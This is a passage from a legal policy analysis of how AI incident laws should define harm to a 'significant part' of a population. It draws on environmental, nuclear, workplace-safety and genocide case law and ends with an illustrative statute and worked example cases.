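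A company could argue that a shutdown isn't "proportionate", but the shutdown would continue in the meantime. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request doesn't pause the order. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but disobeying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

Neither bill has a part clause in its trigger, but both allow partial orders, so officials wouldn't have to choose between shutting down a model for everyone and doing nothing. If Congress added a part clause to either bill, officials would therefore have much less reason than the wildlife agencies had to define a significant part so strictly that almost nothing qualified.

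## Who decides what counts as significant

If Congress added a part clause to one of these bills, somebody would have to decide how big or important a part must be to count as significant. Congress could write a figure into the statute or tell an agency to set one. If it did neither, judges would decide case by case.

The best argument for letting legislators decide what counts as significant is that the decision is mostly a value judgment. An engineer can estimate how many hospitals a cyberattack would close, but has no special authority to say how many closures are tolerable. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly. A figure in a statute is also harder to change than an agency's opinion. The Interior Department, for example, has repeatedly changed its reading of "significant portion of its range" in the Endangered Species Act.

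The argument for letting an agency decide is that legislators know little about AI when they write the law and rarely revisit it. An agency can read incident reports and adjust the threshold. Judges are more independent than legislators or agencies, but they decide only the disputes that people bring to them, often years after the event.

American courts have dealt with this choice many times, mostly in cases about pollution and workplace safety. These cases concern federal agencies, so they are only a guide to state laws such as SB 53.

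### A number that became unworkable

The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of pollution, such as power plants. The act sets the threshold at 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", depending on the permit and the type of source. Those figures suit ordinary pollutants, but a large hotel can easily emit more than 250 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit rules now applied to greenhouse gases too. It then estimated what would happen at the statutory thresholds:

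| | Before | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits per year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Annual cost of administering those permits | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Annual cost of administering those permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

To avoid this, the EPA wrote its own threshold for greenhouse gases, 100,000 tons a year. That was 1,000 times the lower statutory figure.

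The EPA lost on this point at the Supreme Court in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). Justice Scalia wrote that it was hard to imagine a statutory term less ambiguous than a precise number. He said an agency short of money can't change the law, though it can change its own conduct. The EPA's rule declared that small polluters weren't breaking the law, which went further than deciding not to pursue them. Without that rule, private citizens could have sued them, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

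The Court decided that "any air pollutant" in the permit rules didn't have to include greenhouse gases, since the EPA had long read the phrase to exclude harmless substances such as steam. A source such as a hotel therefore didn't need a permit just because it emitted greenhouse gases. The vote on this issue was five to four, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*.

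The EPA lost little in practice. The Court let it require greenhouse gas controls at sources that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants. The government's lawyer said those sources produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources, while the additional sources the EPA had wanted to cover produced 3%. The EPA could also exempt trivial amounts of greenhouse gases from those controls, but it had to show that the amounts were trivial.

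Scalia also rejected the EPA's reading because Congress should "speak clearly" before an agency takes on a power of vast economic importance. Leiter (2014), in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, criticized this as a presumption the Court had invented. The ruling on the numbers doesn't depend on that presumption, so it would stand even if Leiter is right.

An AI law's computing threshold could cause the same problem. Suppose training gets so cheap that 5,000 small companies each use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. By the reasoning in *Utility Air*, an agency couldn't raise the threshold to 10^28 just because it was overwhelmed with paperwork. The statute would have to permit the change. The FRONTIER Act would do so for the computing threshold but not for the $1 billion damage figure.

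The comparison is weaker for a casualty threshold, because a count of deaths measures harm directly. Tons of gas are a rough proxy for harm, and the proxy failed when the EPA applied it to a different gas.

*Utility Air* also shows that when a statute fixes a number, the dispute can move to the words around it. The Court couldn't change the 250-ton threshold, so it read "any air pollutant" narrowly. If judges thought SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties covered too much, they couldn't change the number either, but they could read "materially contribute" or "incident" narrowly.

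### A threshold that judges added

A 1980 dispute about benzene, a chemical in gasoline that can cause leukemia, involved a statute with no numerical threshold. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the Secretary of Labor set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. For toxic materials, the Secretary must choose the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible".

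The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which does this work for the Secretary, presumed no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set each limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1, although the evidence linking benzene to leukemia came mainly from much higher exposures.

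The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens reasoned that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The Secretary therefore had to find a *significant* risk before setting a standard. Stevens warned that OSHA could otherwise impose enormous costs for little benefit, because industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens.

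Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor is.

The second risk is a million times the first, so the illustrations leave most of the question open. They don't even settle the benzene case. An industry witness had estimated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which is at most 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Stevens didn't specify a period for his one-in-a-thousand risk, and the witness's estimate is close to it over a career but far below it over a year.

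Stevens left it to OSHA to decide, in the first instance, which risks were significant. The agency didn't have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

The decision is famous but has limited authority, because only four Justices, including Stevens, agreed that the act requires a finding of significant risk. Only three of them joined the part with the odds. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had delegated a legislative decision without enough guidance.

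Rehnquist's objection would be a serious problem for an AI law that let an agency define "significant", but the Court has since been unreceptive to a strict version of it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that Congress couldn't let the Federal Communications Commission raise money for telephone and internet subsidies without a numerical limit. The Court rejected that argument, partly because a legislature could satisfy such a rule by setting a number too high to limit anything.

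The significant-risk requirement has also affected later decisions. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical monitoring of the workers. But in 1985 the Labor Secretary found that there wasn't enough evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce.

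The benzene case is a warning against an AI statute that requires an agency to remove all risk of catastrophe. Nobody can prove that a capable model has no chance of contributing to one, so the agency could regulate every model, and a court might well add its own threshold. SB 53 already has such a threshold in the word "material", though the word is vague.

The odds don't apply well to a single large disaster. If each of 30,000 workers has a one in a thousand chance of dying, about 30 will die, and researchers can count the deaths. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a single attack that kills 30,000 people, the expected number of deaths is also 30, but almost certainly nobody will die, leaving no deaths to count. A regulator has to decide whether a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that size is significant, a question Stevens never considered.

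His suggestion about monitoring is more useful. He noted that OSHA could require medical tests for workers exposed to less than the legal limit, then lower the limit if the tests showed harm. An AI regulator could similarly collect incident reports about models just below its threshold to find out whether the threshold is too high.

### "Significant" and the risk of prison

In 2004 Michael and Chantell Sackett bought a small lot near Priest Lake, Idaho, and began filling it with dirt and rocks so they could build a house. The EPA told them the lot contained protected wetlands and threatened penalties of more than $40,000 a day.

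The Clean Water Act protects "the waters of the United States". Under the EPA's guidance, this covered certain wetlands that had a "significant nexus" to navigable waters, meaning they significantly affected those waters' chemical, physical and biological condition. The lot was across a 30-foot road from a stream, which fed a creek, which fed the lake. To find a significant effect, the EPA considered the lot together with a large wetland nearby.

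In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), all nine Justices rejected the significant nexus test but split five to four on what should replace it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In Sackett v. EPA, the Supreme Court Cuts Back Federal Regulatory Authority*. Justice Alito's majority opinion held that the act covers a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a protected body of water, so that it's hard to tell where the water ends and the wetland begins.

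Alito's main reason was that the term "significant nexus" does not appear in the Clean Water Act. The EPA took that test from a 2006 opinion by Justice Kennedy. Alito also wanted clear language from Congress before letting a federal agency take so much control of land from states and owners.

Vagueness was another reason. Alito thought the boundary between a significant and an insignificant nexus was "far from clear". Owners therefore couldn't reliably tell whether putting soil on their own land was a crime, and even negligently polluting protected waters can lead to prison.

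The ruling therefore doesn't stop a legislature from using the word "significant". If Congress wrote "a significant part of the population" into an AI law, nobody could object that an agency had made up the test. A developer could still argue that the phrase was too vague, and the argument would be stronger if the penalty were prison.

SB 53's penalties are civil. The FRONTIER Act's prison sentences are for willfully violating an emergency order, which gives the developer something specific to follow. The Sanders-Casar bill would punish reckless violations of the statute itself with up to 20 years in prison, so a vague threshold in that bill would be much easier to challenge.

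AI companies would also be less sympathetic litigants than the Sacketts. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can hire lawyers and ask a regulator for advice, and few people would call that training an ordinary activity like building a house. The concern about federal control of land has no close equivalent in AI either, although Congress and the states disagree about who should regulate AI.

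When the EPA combined the Sacketts' lot with neighboring land, it raised a variation on the denominator problem. Almost any lot contributes to a significant effect if officials may add enough land to it. An AI regulator could likewise combine a brief failure at one clinic with failures at every similar clinic until the total looked significant. Combining the failures may be right if they share a cause, but the statute should make clear when officials can do it.

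Alito's replacement test is easier to apply, but it usually leaves a wetland behind a road or a dike outside the act, even if the lake depends on it. Alito answered that the act doesn't define the EPA's authority by ecological importance. A size-based definition of a significant part would have the same weakness, since it would exclude a small part that everything else relies on.

### Who has the last word on an undefined term?

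From 1984 to 2024, courts had to accept a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous term in a statute if that reading was permissible, even if the judges thought another reading was better. This doctrine was called *Chevron* deference.

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that advantage. Fishing companies had challenged a National Marine Fisheries Service rule, and lower courts had used *Chevron* to uphold it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six Justices, held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. He reasoned that a statute has a single best meaning and that no other reading is permissible.

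Judges can still learn from an agency's reading. Roberts said it may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. This weakens the wildlife agencies' position, because they have repeatedly changed their interpretation of "significant portion of its range."

Congress can also give an agency the power to define a term. One of Roberts's examples is a law requiring companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Commission defines by regulation. A court must then respect Congress's choice and check that the agency has stayed within its authority and explained its decision reasonably.

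The difference would matter a great deal in an AI law. Here are two invented versions of the same clause:

> (a) A developer shall report a fault that disables a significant part of a hospital network.
>
> (b) A developer shall report a fault that disables a significant part of a hospital network, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation.

Suppose the Secretary says that 10% of a network's beds is a significant part, and a developer says 25%. Under (a), the court looks for the best reading and may reject both figures. Under (b), the developer has the much harder task of showing that the Secretary exceeded the power Congress gave or had no good reason for choosing 10%.

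The Secretary's power under (b) would have limits. If the Secretary defined a significant part as one whose failure would disable the entire network, the clause would add nothing to a separate clause about entire networks, so a court could reasonably conclude that Congress hadn't authorized that definition. Delegation therefore doesn't remove the risk that the two clauses will cover the same harm, but it lets officials choose among definitions that keep them distinct.

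Two rulings from 2025 show how judges have separated questions of law from questions of judgment. In January, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some websites over others. The Federal Communications Commission had changed its view of how the law classified broadband several times, and courts had usually deferred to the agency. This time the judges relied on *Loper Bright* and decided the classification themselves.

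In May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's decision about how far to study a project's environmental effects. That decision was a practical judgment within the agency's authority, whereas the court in the net neutrality case had to decide what a statutory term meant.

A federal court would decide independently whether two linked attacks are a "single incident", because that is mostly a question about what the statute means. It would give an AI regulator more leeway in judging whether a model is likely to help someone injure more than 50 people, which is mostly a factual question.

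*Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs only federal agencies, so it doesn't control how state courts treat state agencies. If California added a clause to SB 53 about harm to a significant part, its own courts would decide how much weight to give the state's reading of it.

### Three Mile Island was not "extraordinary"

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Federal law makes it easier for victims to win compensation after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because the companies involved give up some of their legal defenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether the accident qualified.

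The statutory definition, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quoted in its analysis of the accident, requires the Commission to make two determinations. It must determine that the release or radiation outside the site is "substantial", and that it has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damages there. Congress left both judgments to the Commission, which wrote a test for each.

An accident meets the radiation test in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.84 Criterion I* if, for example, at least one person outside the site receives, or is at risk of receiving, more than a listed dose. It meets the damages test in the Commission's *§ 140.85 Criterion II* if, for example, five or more people outside the site die or go to the hospital within 30 days, with objective evidence of injury, or if one person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage.

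The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that Three Mile Island didn't meet the radiation test. An accident has to meet both the radiation test and the damages test, so the Commission made no explicit finding on damages. It acknowledged that the accident was extraordinary in the dictionary sense, but the word had a narrower meaning in the statute.

The Commission had deliberately set a high threshold. According to explanatory text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, ordinary radiation limits include a large safety margin. A release slightly above them is concerning but wouldn't be expected to injure anyone, so "substantial" had to mean much more than that.

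In July 1979, residents of nearby Middletown, with help from the advocacy group Public Citizen, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to classify the accident as extraordinary. According to a letter from the commission, they also asked it to bring its criteria closer to what Congress had intended. The commission published its finding on the accident in April 1980, almost 13 months after the meltdown, but didn't reject the request to change the criteria until 2000. In Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*, an analyst at the group said sarcastically that people near the plant who now had cancer must be comforted.

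The accident destroyed a reactor and frightened the country, but the definition concerns radiation and damage outside the plant, so the finding doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. Many residents still sued, though without the help that the classification would have given them.

The case weakens the argument that an agency will keep a threshold up to date. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed changes to these regulations, but in 2000 its staff recommended withdrawing the proposal, according to a Commission paper. The radiation test was still in the eCFR's *§ 140.84 Criterion I* in June 2026. Legislators who want an agency to revise a threshold should set a deadline for it to decide whether to do so.

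Two details of the radiation test would be useful in an AI law. It counts people who "could have been, or might be" exposed, so officials don't have to wait for injuries. It also treats "one or more related happenings" as one event, and SB 53 has no such counting rule.

An AI regulator couldn't copy the rest so easily. Instruments can measure radiation at a fence, and doctors know roughly what a given dose does to the body. No comparable instrument measures how much danger an escaped model creates. The classification also helped people claim compensation after an accident, so a decision that took a year was still of some use, but a year would be far too long for an order to shut down a model.

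A test that requires both substantial harm and a substantial release also works badly as an early warning. It leaves out near misses, such as a partial meltdown that releases little radiation, just as SB 53's loss-of-control item leaves out escapes that injure nobody.

### "In whole or in part" in genocide law

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". International courts have had to interpret "in part" without a numerical threshold or an agency's guidance.

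In defining genocide, courts have looked for a meaning of "in part" that falls between any part of a group and almost all of it. If any part were enough, the intent to kill a single family because of its religion might count as genocide, while requiring almost everyone would mean that "in part" added very little to "in whole".

The leading case arose from Srebrenica, a Bosnian town where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. In *Prosecutor v. Krstić* (2004), the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the part of the group must be substantial. The chamber first considered the part's size and its share of the group, then its importance. A part that is emblematic of the group or essential to its survival is more likely to be substantial. The judges could also consider where the perpetrators had the power to act.

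About 40,000 Muslims were in Srebrenica, a small percentage of all Bosnian Muslims. The tribunal still found them a substantial part of the group. The town was strategically important to both sides, and the United Nations had declared it a safe area, so its fall would show other Bosnian Muslims how vulnerable they were.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It said the part must be significant enough to affect the group as a whole, but that importance can't entirely replace substantial size. It agreed that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, and found that Serbia hadn't committed the genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it.

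These courts judged a part by its importance to the whole, as the American wildlife agencies wanted to do, but "in part" kept a separate meaning because the courts set a much lower threshold. Being essential to the group's survival can help make a part substantial, but a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that destroying the part would destroy the whole group. The 2014 wildlife policy, by contrast, required that losing a portion would leave the entire species endangered or threatened.

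An AI statute could use the same distinction. Suppose a state's hospital network has one center that treats most of its burn patients. Closing the center would have an impact on the entire network without putting it in danger of failing. The closure would meet a test based on impact but not one based on the network's survival.

The tribunal also rejected the defense's attempt to redefine the part. Krstić's lawyers argued that his forces had killed mainly men of military age, who were only a part of the Muslims of Srebrenica and therefore a part of a part. The judges answered that the relevant part was the whole Muslim community in Srebrenica. Killing its men was evidence of intent to destroy that community, which would struggle to survive without them.

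Genocide law is also a poor model because "in whole or in part" describes what the perpetrator *intended* to destroy, so someone can commit genocide without destroying a substantial part of the group. An AI threshold usually concerns harm that has happened or might happen, regardless of intent.

Fair notice also matters less in genocide cases, because a general who orders mass killings has little basis to complain that he didn't know whether his victims were a substantial part of their group. The tribunal could weigh several factors nine years after the killings, but a developer with a few days to file a report needs a simpler test.

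### Which decisions to delegate

Legislators should set the death threshold themselves. It is the clearest value judgment in these laws, it doesn't go out of date, and an agency has no technical reason to prefer 50 to 500. *Utility Air* suggests that officials won't be able to correct a badly chosen number, so legislators should choose it carefully rather than leave it to an agency.

The case for delegating to an agency is stronger when what counts as significant depends on how a system works. A power grid might keep working after losing 10% of its capacity on a mild day, while a payment network might stop working if it lost a single data center. A legislature is unlikely to set a good percentage for each system, and a single percentage would be wrong for most of them. An agency could set separate figures after studying each system.

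A legislature that wants an agency to define "significant" should say so expressly in the statute, since leaving the term undefined gives the final decision to a court. The legislature can also include a default figure that applies until the agency replaces it. The default would give companies notice from the first day and keep the law working if the agency never wrote its own rule.

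## How to draft a part clause that stays distinct

Having an agency define a significant part doesn't guarantee that the part clause will cover anything the whole clause misses. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service put forward five readings of "significant portion of its range" between 2001 and 2020, and either abandoned each one or lost it in court.

### Two proposals for the Endangered Species Act

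Vucetich, Bruskotter and colleagues, in *A Proposed Policy for Interpreting ‘Significant Portion of Its Range’* (2024), try to work out what a sixth reading would need in order to survive. They conclude that it must at least:

- give the part clause an effect of its own;
- count the percentage of its range that a species has lost, along with anything else that makes a portion important;
- serve the act's purposes, which they take to include the ecological value of having a species present in a place;
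- settle how much loss is unacceptable, in terms specific enough to apply consistently but flexible enough for both wolves and orchids.

The first and last requirements follow fairly directly from the court rulings. The second is more contestable, because in the lizard case Judge Berzon declined to read a percentage into the act. Vucetich and colleagues defend it with an analogy to Shylock's pound of flesh. Losing a pound of heart muscle is fatal, so a small part can be significant because of what it does. But losing 30% of one's flesh is significant whichever 30% it is, even if the person survives.

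Under their proposal, a species is generally endangered once it has disappeared from X% or more of its historic range. Officials would use a lower figure, even zero, for a species that has always had a small range or has become rare everywhere. They could also treat a particular portion of the range as significant for another reason if they explained it.

Vucetich and colleagues use surveys to choose X. Most of a representative sample of 909 Americans put the acceptable loss of a species' historic range below 30%, and conservatives were no more tolerant of loss than liberals. Among 459 conservation scholars, three-quarters put the acceptable loss at 40% or less, and the typical answer was 30%.

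The surveys are weaker evidence than they look because the questions to the public didn't mention costs. The scholars, who were told to consider human needs, accepted somewhat larger losses. The public might have done the same if they had been reminded that protecting a species can stop a farmer from plowing a field.

A bigger difficulty is how many species the rule would cover. Vucetich and colleagues report that most of the land vertebrates in one large study have disappeared from about two-thirds or more of their range. If X were 30%, most of those animals would count as endangered, including some that are secure where they still live. To address the resulting shortage of money, the proposal cites another survey finding, that most Americans would rather give every endangered species basic protection than protect some fully and others not at all. Spreading protection this way may be a sensible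 use of a small budget, but a list that included most vertebrates would no longer help officials see which are most at risk.

*Significant Portion of Its Range* (2020), an article by Yale law student Doan, separates two choices that earlier disputes had often conflated: whether a portion must be essential to the species' survival to count as significant, and whether danger there triggers protection for the whole species or only in that portion.

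| | Protect only the portion | Protect the whole species |
|---|---|---|
| **The species depends on the portion** | Redundant trigger, and the act doesn't allow partial listings | Redundant trigger, as in the 2014 policy |
| **The species can survive without the portion** | Flexible, but the act doesn't allow partial listings | Doan's choice |

Doan admits that protecting only the threatened portion might be better policy, but thinks the wording of the act rules it out. Legislators writing a new AI law can choose to protect only that portion.

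Several definitions would fit Doan's choice. A portion could be significant if losing it would raise the species' chance of extinction to half of what "threatened" requires. If "threatened" meant a 40% chance, for example, a portion would count if its loss raised the chance to 20%. Doan worries that this cutoff would be arbitrary. Another definition would protect places where new species may be evolving, but evolution takes millennia, and Doan concedes that a law written on that timescale may be naive. A third would depend on what the species contributes to the local ecosystem. But ecosystem health has no clear endpoint like extinction, and one tiny but important portion could lead to restrictions everywhere.

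Doan thinks the most plausible option is a percentage of the range in which the species is in danger. It would be predictable, but courts have been hostile to percentages, and industry and environmental groups would each argue for a different one. Doan wrote four years before *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. An agency that picked 30% today would have to persuade a judge that 30% was the best reading of a statute with no number in it. Legislators can avoid that problem by writing the number into the statute.

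### A test to run before the vote

For Doan, a definition is acceptable only if some species meet one clause but not the other. Drafters of an AI law can apply the same test before a vote. They should describe a realistic case that meets only the part clause, to check that it covers something the other clause doesn't. They should also describe a serious incident that meets neither clause, to check that the part clause doesn't cover every serious incident.

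Two amendments that Congress considered in 1978 but did not adopt show why both cases are necessary. One would have changed "significant" to "essential" in the phrase "significant portion of its range". If a portion is essential to a species, it is very hard to find a case in which the portion is in danger and the species isn't. The other amendment would have deleted "significant". That clause would have been distinct, but danger in a single valley could have triggered it.

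The test works only if drafters apply every word of the definition to their examples. The wildlife agencies failed to do this with the coelacanth and the giant manta ray.

### Define the part without asking about the whole

According to Vucetich and colleagues, the Service repeatedly applied the wrong test. The act refers to a significant portion of a species' range, but the Service asked which portion was significant *to the survival of the entire species*, which gave the part clause the same meaning as the whole clause.

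The examples with chances of extinction showed that probabilities can keep the two clauses distinct, and Doan accepts this. Doan still objects, fairly, that the agency would just calculate the same risk in two ways and could try the second if it disliked the first result. A clause that is distinct only because of how two probabilities multiply is also likely to confuse the judges who have to apply it.

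Even that gap can disappear in an incident clause. Suppose a part of a power grid is significant only if its failure always causes the rest to fail. The rest would then fail within moments of the part, so no incident could meet the part clause alone for longer than that.

The easiest way to avoid this is to define the part by size, such as the share of customers without power, but then a small part with an important job may not count. Doan mentions a definition that would help, under which a portion of one species' range is significant if losing the species there would endanger *another* species. A grid substation might serve only 2% of a state's customers but power the pumps for a city's water. A statute could treat the substation as significant because of the water supply, whether or not losing it would bring down the rest of the grid.

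Doan doubts that this definition works for wildlife because it would protect many areas that don't matter to the act's goals. Substations raise the same problem, since nearly every one supplies something somebody needs. Drafters could address this by naming the few services that count, such as water, hospitals and emergency calls.

### Set a floor and name the denominator

In 2020 the Service removed gray wolves from the protected list across the lower 48 states. The Service suggested in its rule that some wolves contributed to the species' resilience, but not enough to be "meaningful". In 2022 a federal court in California rejected that reading. The Service hadn't set a threshold for "meaningfulness", so the court couldn't tell whether the part clause had an independent meaning or was redundant again.

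Replacing one vague adjective with another therefore doesn't help much. Vucetich and colleagues compare "significant" with other legal limits on harm, such as the rule that employers must keep lead in workplace air to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. Choosing 50 required a value judgment, but anyone with the right instrument can check whether an employer meets the limit. A floor such as 10% of customers can also be checked. It excludes trivial outages and lets a court see at once that the part clause covers something the whole clause doesn't.

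A percentage also needs a denominator, and if the statute leaves it vague, it can be disputed in court, as it was in the wolf cases. Environmental groups challenged the Service's 2024 refusal to list a population of wolves in the western United States, and Judge Molloy ruled for them in August 2025, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025). One of his reasons, quoted in Wildlife Management Institute's *Federal Judge Sends Northern Rockies Wolf ESA Status Back to FWS*, was that the Service hadn't considered the wolves' *historic* range when it applied the part clause.

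In a letter to the Service's director, Rep. Bergman's office complains that this ruling and the 2022 one in effect require a species to reoccupy its entire historic range before it can leave the list. That seems exaggerated, since an agency can consider lost territory without demanding all of it back. But the office has a point about the text, because the act never specifies which range it means.

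Vucetich and colleagues claim that their rule works with either historic or current range. For current range, they define the term to include places where the species no longer lives but could return, which they admit is an awkward use of English. Congress could have prevented the dispute by putting "historic" or "current" before "range".

Drafters of AI statutes face the same choice whenever the harm itself shrinks the group. Suppose a faulty model locks 12,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers out of their accounts, and 5,000 of them move to another bank before the count. Counting only current customers, the fault affected 7,000 of 95,000, or 7.4%. Counting everyone who was a customer the day before the fault, the share is 12%. If the statute sets a 10% floor, the bank could fall below it because harmed customers left, so the statute should base the count on the group as it stood before the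 incident.

### State what each clause does

The wildlife agencies adopted a strict test for what counts as a significant part. Officials have less reason to do the same if a statute sets out what each clause restricts.

If a statute leaves the consequences to regulation, as the Endangered Species Act does for threatened species, its effects can also change greatly from one year to the next. Regulations that the Biden administration reinstated in 2024 generally gave newly listed threatened species protection similar to that of endangered ones. The Service dropped that default in July 2026 and will write separate rules for individual species, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026). A "threatened" label now brings less automatic protection than it did in 2025, although Congress hasn't changed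 the act.

If the clauses concern future harm, they should also use the same word for likelihood. In March 2026 a federal court considered a regulation that let the wildlife agencies ignore some harmful effects of a project unless those effects were "reasonably certain to occur". The government argued that this meant the same as "likely", the standard in the Endangered Species Act. National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026) reports that the court disagreed and struck the phrase down.

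An AI law could create the same problem by accident. Suppose its whole clause covers a fault "likely" to disable an entire hospital network, while its part clause covers a fault "reasonably certain" to disable a significant part of it. A court would probably assume the difference was deliberate. A fault with a 60% chance of disabling the entire network might then fall under the whole clause but not the part clause. That result would be absurd, because disabling the entire network disables every part of it.

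### Keep both questions open

Even a good definition has no effect if officials never apply it, as happened under the rule that Judge Sullivan struck down in the bat case. Drafters can prevent this by specifying that a finding under one clause is no reason to skip the other.

To limit the work, the statute could let officials skip the question of whether harm to a significant part meets the separate trigger when the answer wouldn't change anyone's duties or powers. For example, if an outage has already triggered every available duty and power, nobody needs to measure the harm to one part.

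Drafters can also add a rule of construction, which tells courts how to read the statute, to make each clause apply independently. Courts already presume that every clause has its own effect (the rule against surplusage), and this provision would turn that presumption into a direct command from the legislature. But it wouldn't help if the definition leaves the part clause covering only cases that another clause already covers.

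### Delegate a named decision, within limits

If a statute doesn't expressly let an agency define "significant", a new administration can argue for a new reading. On 10 July 2026 the two wildlife agencies rescinded a decades-old definition of "harm" that had included some destruction of habitat. According to National Law Review, they said *Loper Bright* required them to adopt what they saw as the statute's "single best meaning". An agency could reinterpret "significant part" in an AI law on the same grounds.

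Agencies also get into trouble when they add a threshold that nobody authorized. Surveys after 2010 found only 18 to 39 Sierra Nevada red foxes. The Service listed the population as endangered in 2021 but decided that designating critical habitat, the areas important to its recovery, wasn't "prudent". Attridge reports in *Judge slams feds for failing to protect Sierra Nevada red fox* that Judge Dale Drozd rejected the decision, partly because the Service had required the threat to the fox's habitat to be "significant". The regulation didn't contain that word, and adding it widened an exception that Congress had meant to keep narrow.

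An AI statute should therefore specify which term the agency may define and the range allowed. If the agency can set the share that counts as significant anywhere from 5% to 25%, it can respond to new evidence but can't raise the figure to 95%, which would make the part clause almost redundant. The statute should also forbid the agency from making a part's significance depend on what happens to the whole.

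### A specimen with four cases

The invented clauses below combine these methods. They cover incidents that have already happened and would apply alongside a fixed death threshold like the one in SB 53.

> *Illustration only*
>
> **1. Definitions.** (a) A "group" is (i) the residents of a city, town or village, according to the latest federal census, or (ii) all customers in one state for one service (electricity, water, telephone or payment), from any supplier, on the day before the incident.
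>
> (b) An incident "harms" a resident who dies or suffers a serious injury, and a customer who loses the service for at least four hours in a row.
>
> (c) A "significant part" of a group is at least 5 percent of the residents and at least 20 people, or at least 10 percent of the customers and at least 1,000 customers.
>
> (d) Events that have a common cause and begin within the same 30 days are one incident.
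>
> **2. Whole group.** If a frontier model materially contributes to an incident that harms at least 95 percent of a group of ten or more, the developer shall report it within 24 hours, and the Secretary may suspend all use of the model for up to 14 days.
>
> **3. Significant part.** If a frontier model materially contributes to an incident that harms a significant part of a group, the developer shall report it within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend for up to 14 days the uses of the model that share the incident's cause.
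>
> **4. Regulations.** The Secretary may by regulation change the percentage of customers in section 1(c) for a particular service to any figure from 5 to 25 percent. The Secretary may not make significance depend on whether harm to a part would harm or endanger the rest of the group.
>
> **5. Construction.** Sections 2 and 3 apply independently. A finding under one is not a reason to decline a finding under the other. If both apply, the earlier deadline governs and the Secretary may use either power.

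The "whole" clause sets its threshold at 95% because a few houses will always have their own generator or well, so a threshold of "all" would never be met. The suspension power in the "part" clause depends on the cause of the harm rather than its location, as in the clinic example.

Suppose a frontier model materially contributes to each of these incidents:

| Case | Share of the group harmed | Whole clause | Part clause | More than 50 casualties in a single incident |
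|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-day power failure cuts off 12% of a state's customers, and 30 people die | 12% of customers | No | Yes | No |
| A chemical leak kills 60 people in a town of 900 | 6.7% of residents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment systems fail nationwide for one hour, and nobody dies | None, because the outage is under four hours | No | No | No |
| 400 separate incidents in 400 towns kill two people each | Fewer than 20 people in every town | No | No | No |

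Of the four cases, only the power failure meets the part clause and no other trigger. It is also the only one that the specimen's part clause would add to a law with SB 53's casualty threshold, assuming property damage stayed below $1 billion. It would not have qualified if the specimen had treated a part as significant only when its failure brings down the rest of the grid, because 88% of customers still had power.

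With 60 deaths, the town meets both the fixed number and the part clause. With 45, it would meet only the part clause, since 45 is exactly 5% of 900. But if the threshold were 7%, even 60 deaths wouldn't meet the part clause, and no calculation can prove that the right threshold is 5% rather than 7%.

The payments outage shows that the part clause has a limit. Every customer in every state lost the service, but one hour was too short to meet either clause. If the outage had lasted six hours, it would have met both, and the developer would have had 24 hours to report it. Some regulators would want to know about the one-hour failure as a warning of something worse. A trigger that requires no harm would suit that purpose better than a shorter minimum duration, which would also cover many routine faults.

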